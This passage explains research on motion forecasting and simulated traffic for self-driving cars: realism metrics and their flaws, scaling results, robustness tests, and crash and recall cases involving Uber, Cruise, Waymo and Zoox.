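Later methods start from a trained SMART model and let it run. In CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", the training procedure picks, from the model's most probable next movements, the one that ends closest to the recording. The model then learns the right continuation from there. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) explains that this provides closed-loop practice without any data beyond the recordings. The deviations are ones the model is likely to make, unlike SMART's random replacements.

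Ahmadi and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Their reward is the realism score itself. Since that score describes a whole set of rollouts, they need a way to tell which rollouts in the set were good. They remove one rollout at a time and calculate

reward of rollout *i* = (average score with one rollout removed) − (score without rollout *i*).

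Suppose a set has four rollouts, and removing each in turn gives scores of 0.78, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79. The average is 0.78, so the rewards are 0, +0.01, 0 and −0.01. Removing the second rollout leaves the lowest score, so the model learns to produce more rollouts like it. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the original SMART.

The researchers also tried other rewards. These are results on the validation set, where the standard error of the realism score is about 0.0003:

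| Reward | Realism | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 0.7804 | 1.302 m |
| Low distance from the recording | 0.7801 | 1.320 m |
| No collisions and staying on the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 m |
| Realism score | 0.7830 | 1.315 m |

Rewarding closeness to the recording neither made the simulation more realistic nor reduced the distance error. Rewarding safe driving made the simulation slightly less realistic by Waymo's measure.

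*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to SMART and CAT-K models. UniMotion, the shared network for prediction, simulation and planning, combines closed-loop imitation with rewards for realistic motion and for avoiding collisions.

#### Scores up to 2026

Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated the test scores of earlier simulators with the 2025 weights:

| Simulator | Realism |
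|---|---|
| SMART, original entry | 0.7755 |
| SMART, retrained by Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7824 |
| UniMM | 0.7839 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7856 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |

For comparison, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.3985 for a simulator that keeps every agent at constant velocity. The top entries score far above this simplest method but very close to each other. Retraining SMART raised its score by 0.0069, more than any newer method in the table gained over the retrained version.

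Song and colleagues report scores of 0.7851 for UniMotion, 0.7846 for CAT-K and 0.7829 for UniMM. The CAT-K and UniMM scores are 0.001 lower than in the table above, probably because older entries have no score for red lights and Ahmadi and colleagues assumed a perfect one. This assumption shifts the scores by nearly as much as the gap between RLFTSim and CAT-K, so the published figures don't establish whether RLFTSim or UniMotion is the more realistic simulator. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that scores have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure.

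### What the realism score rewards

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score with altered copies of the recordings. Collisions and leaving the road now account for half of the score, and Waymo records only whether they happen in a rollout, not how often. Starting from collision-free recordings, Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 copies, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of one copy barely changed the score.

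The score also depends on errors in the data. In 5,000 WOMD training scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as bounding boxes that are slightly too large and so appear to touch. A simulator scores higher if it reproduces these events. When Cornelisse copied the recordings exactly but marked every agent as free of collisions and always on the road, the score was 0.72, which would have placed 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

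Part of this criticism applies to a different use of the score. Cornelisse wants to judge software that drives a car, which should avoid human mistakes. Simulated traffic should include some of those mistakes, because a test in which everybody drives perfectly would be too easy. That is why Montali and colleagues warn against removing collisions, but their argument doesn't apply to collisions that appear in the labels and never happened.

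A model can also score higher on realism than another and still drive less safely. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes agents that learn mainly by driving among copies of themselves, with a little human data to keep their style natural. They scored 0.725 for realism. A SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its drives. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports how often all moving agents collide, leave the road and break traffic rules, alongside Waymo's score, because that score covers only selected agents.

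Researchers can evaluate the ego vehicle's driving with Waymax, a Waymo simulator that runs on WOMD scenes and can also produce entries for the Sim Agents challenge. In these evaluations, the ego vehicle has to make progress as well as avoid collisions. WOMD didn't originally include the ego vehicle's intended route, so a simulation couldn't show whether a left turn was correct.

Version 1.3.1 added this information. Its *sdc_paths* routes include positions, distances along the route and a label showing whether the route leads where the car should go. Waymo says researchers can now calculate all of Waymax's measures, including progress along the route and wrong-way driving.

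### Do better forecasts lead to better driving?

Several studies suggest that better forecasting scores don't reliably lead to better driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, studied the ego vehicle's path on nuPlan. They concluded that predicting what the human driver did and driving well in simulation are misaligned tasks. The best open-loop predictions came from a model whose only information about the scene was the centre line of the lane to follow. Such a model can copy a driver's speed and direction quite accurately, but it can't brake for pedestrians because it has no information about them.

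*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines forecasts of other road users instead. It connects different forecasters to planners in an interactive simulation and finds that accuracy on a fixed dataset poorly predicts how well the ego vehicle drives. One reason is that a forecast changes what the ego vehicle does, which changes how others respond, so the traffic differs from one forecaster to another. Another is computing time, since an accurate forecast may arrive too late to be useful.

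On WOMD, too, more accurate simulators are not always more realistic. In a comparison by Wu, Gao and colleagues under the 2023 rules, QCNeXt, a successor to QCNet, had the lowest minADE of all the simulators, 1.08 metres, but also the lowest realism score, 0.454. An entry based on MultiPath had nearly twice the minADE and a slightly higher realism score of 0.477. Across all the 2023 entries, Montali and colleagues found that simulators with a lower minADE tended to be more realistic, but the two rankings differed.

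These comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. Song and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they trained the same UniMotion network either to forecast complete trajectories or to predict the next token:

| Training | Forecast minADE | Simulation minADE | Motion realism | Interaction realism | Map realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories | 0.667 m | 1.30 m | 0.440 | 0.774 | 0.895 |
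| Next token | 0.770 m | 1.41 m | 0.488 | 0.796 | 0.915 |

The version trained on complete trajectories was closer to the recordings in both tasks, but its simulated traffic was less realistic in all three respects. minADE counts only the best of several predicted paths, while realism depends on all 32 rollouts. Training UniMotion on both tasks, however, improved its forecasts without making its simulations less realistic.

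These WOMD results show that a model's rank can change when it has to act on its own output. They don't measure how well a car drives, because a realistic simulator also has to imitate hesitant and careless people.

### Waymo's scaling study

The strongest evidence that forecasting and driving improve together comes from Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo. They trained 84 models of the same design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 5.6 million miles (about 447,000 hours) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received 5 seconds of history and predicted 11 seconds of motion for eight agents, including the ego vehicle.

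Computing power for training can go into a larger model or more training examples. At each of seven levels of computing power, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more examples, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to *C*^0.44, where *C* is the computing power. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers summarise this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Their best models were still about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in real time in a car.

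The loss of the best models followed a power law with a constant added,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *b* is negative and *L*∞ is a floor that more computing power can't lower. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in traffic. It may also come from the limits of the data or from the simplified description of the scene that the models receive. Distance errors fell along with the loss.

To test whether more samples could substitute for a larger model, the researchers also drew between 8 and 1,024 trajectories from models of different sizes and reduced each set to six. More samples made a small model competitive with a larger one up to a point, beyond which the larger model took less computation. The researchers also trained models without the ego vehicle's trajectories and found that 10 miles of observing other drivers were as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of recorded driving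 by the ego vehicle. All the observed drivers were near a Waymo car, so this ratio might differ for recordings from other sources.

#### From predicting to driving

To test the models in closed loop, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each one to plan a path for the ego vehicle along a given route. Each model then drove for 30 seconds per scene, among a mix of replayed road users and simulated ones that could react. Ten times a second, it generated 128 possible paths *y*₁ to *y*₁₂₈. The simulation followed the first tenth of a second of the path with the lowest value of

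(1/128) Σⱼ ADE(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − *α* [progress(*y*ᵢ) − average progress],

where ADE is the average distance between two paths. The first part favours a path that resembles many of the others, and the second favours one that gets further along the route. The researchers adjusted *α* for every model so that all of them were about equally assertive. Otherwise a model might have appeared better only because it drove more cautiously.

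A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or got significantly further or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, following the same form of curve as the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues plot the failures but don't state the counts in the text, so the size of the improvement in practice is hard to judge. They caution that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving.

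Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what the human driver did, which the training loss also penalises, so the measure of failure is more likely to agree with the loss. A planner that safely overtakes a slow van might count as a failure if the human stayed behind it. The result is therefore better evidence that larger models imitate human driving more reliably in closed loop than that they drive more safely.

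#### Why both findings can be true

Baniodeh and colleagues list seven earlier studies that found a weak link between open-loop and closed-loop results, but note that these studies compared different kinds of models. One model may forecast better than another because of its training loss, its architecture or the way it selects trajectories, none of which necessarily helps it drive. In their scaling study, they kept the design the same and changed only the amount of computation, data and parameters. A larger model of the same kind probably learns more about traffic in general, which helps with both forecasting and driving.

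The same distinction applies to WOMD's leaderboards. The scaling study supports the expectation that a forecaster which improves through more data and computation will also do better in simulation. But DONUT-NLL's final error fell when its developers selected the six trajectories by a different rule, without changing what the model had learned, and the study gives no reason to expect better driving from that kind of improvement.

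Outside researchers can't repeat the study, because it uses Waymo's private recordings instead of WOMD. They could run a smaller version by training one forecaster at several sizes on WOMD, letting each drive in Waymax, and measuring progress along the routes from WOMD version 1.3.1.

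## Where forecasts fail, in tests and on real roads

WOMD's training and test scenes come from the same cities, the same company's cars and the same labelling system. On the road, a forecaster may have to handle streets, vehicles and sensor errors that are missing from its training data. Researchers have imitated some of these differences by deleting agents from scenes, adding errors to the tracks that models take as input, and training models on one dataset and testing them on another. Crash reports describe a few cases in which a forecast failed in traffic.

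### Deleting the agents that don't matter

A parked car at the far end of a car park shouldn't change the forecast for a car on the road. To test this, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) had people watch the 20-second segments behind WOMD's validation set and mark every agent that influenced the ego vehicle's driving. Five people labelled each scene and were told to include an agent if they were unsure. An agent counted as causal if even one person marked it. This rule matters because the test depends on the remaining agents being irrelevant, and 24 per cent of the causal agents had only one vote.

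On average, 13 per cent of the agents in a scene were causal. These agents averaged 28 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians, probably because they share the road with the ego vehicle, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

The researchers then deleted all the non-causal agents and had several models predict the ego vehicle's path. Those agents had not affected the driving, so the true path stayed the same, and the forecasts should have too.

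The average minADE hides most of the effect, because deletion makes some forecasts better and others worse. If the errors in two scenes change from 0.4 and 0.4 metres to 0.6 and 0.2, the average is still 0.4, although both forecasts moved. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its sign:

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Average change per scene | Change relative to minADE |
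|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all agents | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% |

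When the irrelevant agents were removed, the average error rose by only 2 to 8 per cent, but the typical change in a single scene was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. The error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, by more than a metre in a minority, and by up to 8 metres in a few. In one scene, Scene Transformer predicted the ego vehicle's right turn with those agents present but missed it without them.

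Models with a lower minADE did not reliably show a smaller relative change. The joint version of Scene Transformer was more sensitive than the marginal one, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that joint training makes a model attend more to irrelevant agents.

The models distinguish causal agents from irrelevant ones to some extent. Deleting the causal agents, which can change the right answer, changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across the models. Deleting an equal number of irrelevant agents changed it by 0.051 metres, and deleting all the irrelevant agents changed it by 0.131. Much of that last change therefore comes from emptying the scene. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such empty scenes are rare in the training data. They also found forecasts that broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion, which suggests that the models had inferred the drivable area partly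 from other cars, even though the models also received the map.

Some of the changes may be reasonable, because one agent's behavior can help predict another's without influencing it. If a car in the next lane stops at a red light, the ego vehicle's driver responds to the light, not the car. But WOMD often lacks the state of the light, and then the stopped car is the forecaster's best evidence for it. The labels can't separate this useful dependence from an accidental one, such as a link between turning right and the number of cars in a distant car park. The test also covers only forecasts for the ego vehicle, whereas a planner mostly needs forecasts for other agents.

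Simple changes to training made the models steadier. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary agents during training, the average change for MultiPath++ fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its minADE fell from 0.900 to 0.819. Randomly removing moving agents as well reduced the change to 0.209 metres but raised minADE to 0.948.

The researchers also used the human labels to remove only non-causal agents, in a different set-up that added validation scenes to the training data. This reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres. The rule about stationary agents, which needs no labels, gave a larger improvement. Training on more of the original data also reduced the sensitivity, both in metres and relative to minADE.

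### New datasets and new cities

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD to a common format, with 2 seconds of history and a 6-second forecast for vehicles. They then trained models on one dataset and tested them on the others. Their score is the minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave to its best trajectory. A trajectory that ends 2 metres from the truth scores 2.25 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 2.81 if it gave it 0.1. Lower is better. These are the results for MTR:

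| Trained on | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| WOMD | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

When tested on WOMD, the model trained on nuScenes had more than three times the error of the model trained on WOMD. The WOMD-trained model transferred best, but its error on Argoverse 2 was still 75 per cent higher than that of a model trained on Argoverse 2. Two other forecasters, Wayformer and the much smaller AutoBot, showed the same pattern.

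WOMD's size explains only part of its advantage. When each training set was limited to 30,000 samples, AutoBot trained on WOMD still did better on Argoverse 2 than AutoBot trained on nuScenes (4.04 against 4.48, where lower is better). The WOMD-trained model also did slightly better on nuScenes than the one trained on Argoverse 2 (4.42 against 4.67). Feng and colleagues credit the variety of WOMD's scenes. WOMD's share of turns is about twice that of the other two datasets, which is consistent with Waymo's search for difficult recordings.

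Training MTR on WOMD, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes together, instead of only on the dataset it was tested on, made no difference to its score on WOMD and little difference on Argoverse 2. It helped most on nuScenes, where the score improved from 2.86 to 2.27 and the model became the best public entry on the leaderboard at the time.

Differences between datasets include the labelling as well as the traffic. To reduce the influence of labelling, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on one city at a time within nuPlan, using 10,000 samples from each:

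| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained on Singapore data had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues expected because traffic there keeps left. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on Boston data did better in Singapore than in Pittsburgh. Street layout and local driving habits presumably matter too. The training sets and the model were small, so a large forecaster might lose less accuracy in a new city.

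Later evidence from simulation is milder. The traffic simulator SMART's realism score on WOMD fell only slightly when it was trained on nuPlan instead of WOMD. But a model can keep most of its realism score and still predict individual paths badly.

Testing on WOMD alone can't reveal this kind of loss, because all six of its cities are in the United States and each appears in both the training and test data.

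### Rare manoeuvres

Between 54 and 68 per cent of the trajectories in the three datasets are straight, and U-turns are very rare. Feng and colleagues broke down MTR's score on nuScenes by type of movement, for a model trained on nuScenes alone and for one trained on all three datasets:

| Movement | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
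| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |

The first model's error was three times as large for right U-turns as for driving straight. The extra data removed most of that gap, but the test set has so few U-turns that the exact figures for them are uncertain. Feng and colleagues write that the larger training set helped with every type of movement, but in their figures the error for stationary vehicles rose slightly.

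They also sorted the cases by how far a Kalman filter's forecast, which extrapolates from past motion, was from the truth after 6 seconds. For uncommon manoeuvres, where the filter was off by 30 to 50 metres, training on all three datasets cut MTR's error from 4.52 to 2.97. Where the filter was off by 50 to 100 metres, the error fell only from 4.25 to 4.20. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes to a halt within 30 metres belongs in the second group, because the filter predicts that it will travel 90 metres.

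### From clean tracks to noisy ones

A forecaster in a car receives tracks from onboard software. These tracks can contain large errors in position and speed, show physically inconsistent motion, or split one vehicle's path into several pieces. Ettinger and colleagues avoided such tracks in WOMD so that researchers could work on how road users move and interact instead of on overcoming noise. That makes sense for comparing models, but it makes the task easier than the one on the road.

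Small errors in the tracked history cause larger errors in an 8-second forecast. Suppose the tracker places a crawling car 0.2 metres too far back at the start of its one-second history and 0.2 metres too far forward at the end. A forecaster that relies on those two positions overestimates the speed by 0.4 metres per second. After 8 seconds its prediction is 3.4 metres too far ahead, outside WOMD's 3-metre limit for a slow vehicle.

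Errors in direction are worse at higher speeds. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a heading error of 3 degrees moves the predicted end point 4.2 metres sideways, more than the 2.8 metres allowed at that speed. A good forecaster reduces this error by averaging over all 11 positions and using the lane as a guide.

Offboard tracks may also contain information about the future, because the labelling system uses later scans to correct earlier positions. If a car starts to brake just after the forecast begins, its corrected earlier positions could already show it slowing slightly. A forecaster could learn to use this information, which an onboard tracker can't supply.

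Measurements of how much imperfect tracking worsens forecasts are limited. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) compares three forecasters trained and tested on tracks with randomly missing positions. With up to 60 per cent of positions dropped, the miss rate rose, relative to its starting value, by 3.6 per cent for the paper's own model and by roughly 30 to 40 per cent for the other two. The test was easier than real driving because the models received a marker for each missing point and always had the latest position, whereas a real tracker can report a wrong position without warning.

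*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) also studies that problem, using artificial noise and a real tracker. It concludes that careful tracking can improve forecasts considerably, but that a noisy tracker can hinder them. A model that works without tracks may then be more robust.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins et al., 2026) describes two established remedies for tracking errors. Some forecasters rely less on the tracker by working from video or separate detections, while others clean up the tracked history before using it. The paper's own method passes the tracker's uncertainty to the forecaster, which can then rely less on doubtful observations, much as newer models do with doubtful parts of an online map.

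Researchers could measure the loss directly on WOMD, using its lidar data for the first second of each window. They could run an ordinary detector and tracker on those scans without using later frames, give the resulting tracks to a forecaster, and compare its score with the one it gets from Waymo's tracks.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator on board. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but "did not correctly predict her path".

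Uber's software based each prediction on the type of object and its tracked history. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it changed its mind about the type, it ignored the object's earlier positions, and it changed its mind about the woman repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
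|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the left lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

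The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might have helped, because the software could use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk, as long as the classification stayed the same.

The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid violent stops for false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake at full force when braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 mph.

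A correct forecast would have left the car room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking from that speed within the software's own limits takes about 42 metres, or 62 with the one-second delay.

The forecast was one failure among several. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly, having an inadequate safety culture and putting one operator in the car instead of two. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid the collision. It also put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

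### Two Cruise recalls

US companies report recalls, including recalls of driving software, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The explanations and the claims about repairs in these reports are the companies' own.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (Cruise, 2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022 involving a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another vehicle approached at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the junction to avoid a frontal collision. The other vehicle drove straight on instead and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The crash injured two people (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software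 after crash*).

The predicted right turn fitted the lane markings better than it fitted the vehicle's speed. Turning right with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of more than twice gravity, so the driver would have had to slow down a lot first. A forecaster should therefore have treated going straight on as a serious possibility. Cruise argued that its car chose the lesser of two risks, and the police put most of the blame on the speeding driver.

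Cruise first stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July it installed software that makes better predictions in all 80 affected vehicles. Cruise determined that a car running the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash.

The second case began with a software update that Cruise released in January 2023, which could mispredict the motion of vehicles with a joint in the middle. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), one of its cars was behind an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March as the bus pulled out of a stop. The car's sensors first detected both halves of the bus, and then the rear half hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the hidden front half would keep moving and pull the rear half forward. The car braked too late and ran into the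 back of the bus.

Claims Journal (2023) reported that the crash caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise updated the 300 affected vehicles two days later. The software had direct evidence that the rear of the bus was slowing but gave more weight to a prediction about a part it could no longer detect.

### A towed pickup and a car in a driveway

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

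Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, but does not give the path the software predicted. The pickup's angle probably made its motion hard to predict. A car normally moves roughly in the direction it points, but this pickup faced backwards and did not follow directly behind the truck. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. The second collision also shows that cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake until the company changes their shared software.

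Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a different kind of error after one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that when a robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path accordingly. If the vehicle stopped instead, the robotaxi had too little time to respond.

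The collision caused no injuries. Zoox paused its driverless service and resumed it two days later, but only where speeds stayed below 40 mph. It had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

Stopping and pulling out are both easy to imagine here. Zoox said the fault was in how much confidence the software gave to one of them. WOMD tests such confidence only indirectly, because mAP uses only the order of the confidence scores.

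Another Zoox recall is harder to classify. In April 2024, a motorcycle moving between lanes in San Francisco ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle that had braked hard. Zoox told regulators that its software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision", which could mean a bad forecast or a bad estimate of the motorcycle's current position. NHTSA examined hard braking by Zoox vehicles, from this and other causes, and found that it had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries.

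### What Waymo's fleet record measures

Recall reports don't show how often forecasts fail. A wrong forecast usually isn't made public if the car avoids a crash, and most of these reports don't count the similar situations that went well. Cruise did give a count for its 2022 case, reporting one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars through June 2026. It found that the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

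This is strong evidence about the whole system, but the result depends on the sensors, the planner, the brakes, the speeds Waymo allows and what other drivers do, as well as on the forecaster. A cautious planner can make up for a poor forecast by leaving a larger gap. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 serious errors and the rest of the system prevents a crash in 998 of them. The number of crashes would fall from two to one if the forecaster made half as many errors, but also if the planner coped with 999 of the original 1,000.

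The record also combines many software versions, so it doesn't show how much any one change to the forecaster improved safety. And it counts only crashes with injuries, so neither collision with the towed pickup would appear in it, even though Waymo issued a recall over the prediction error that caused them.

To measure how much the forecaster contributes to crashes, engineers would have to change only the forecaster and compare the crashes that result. They could do this in simulation, but even there it is difficult with Waymo's newer system, because a single decoder both predicts other road users and generates the car's own path.
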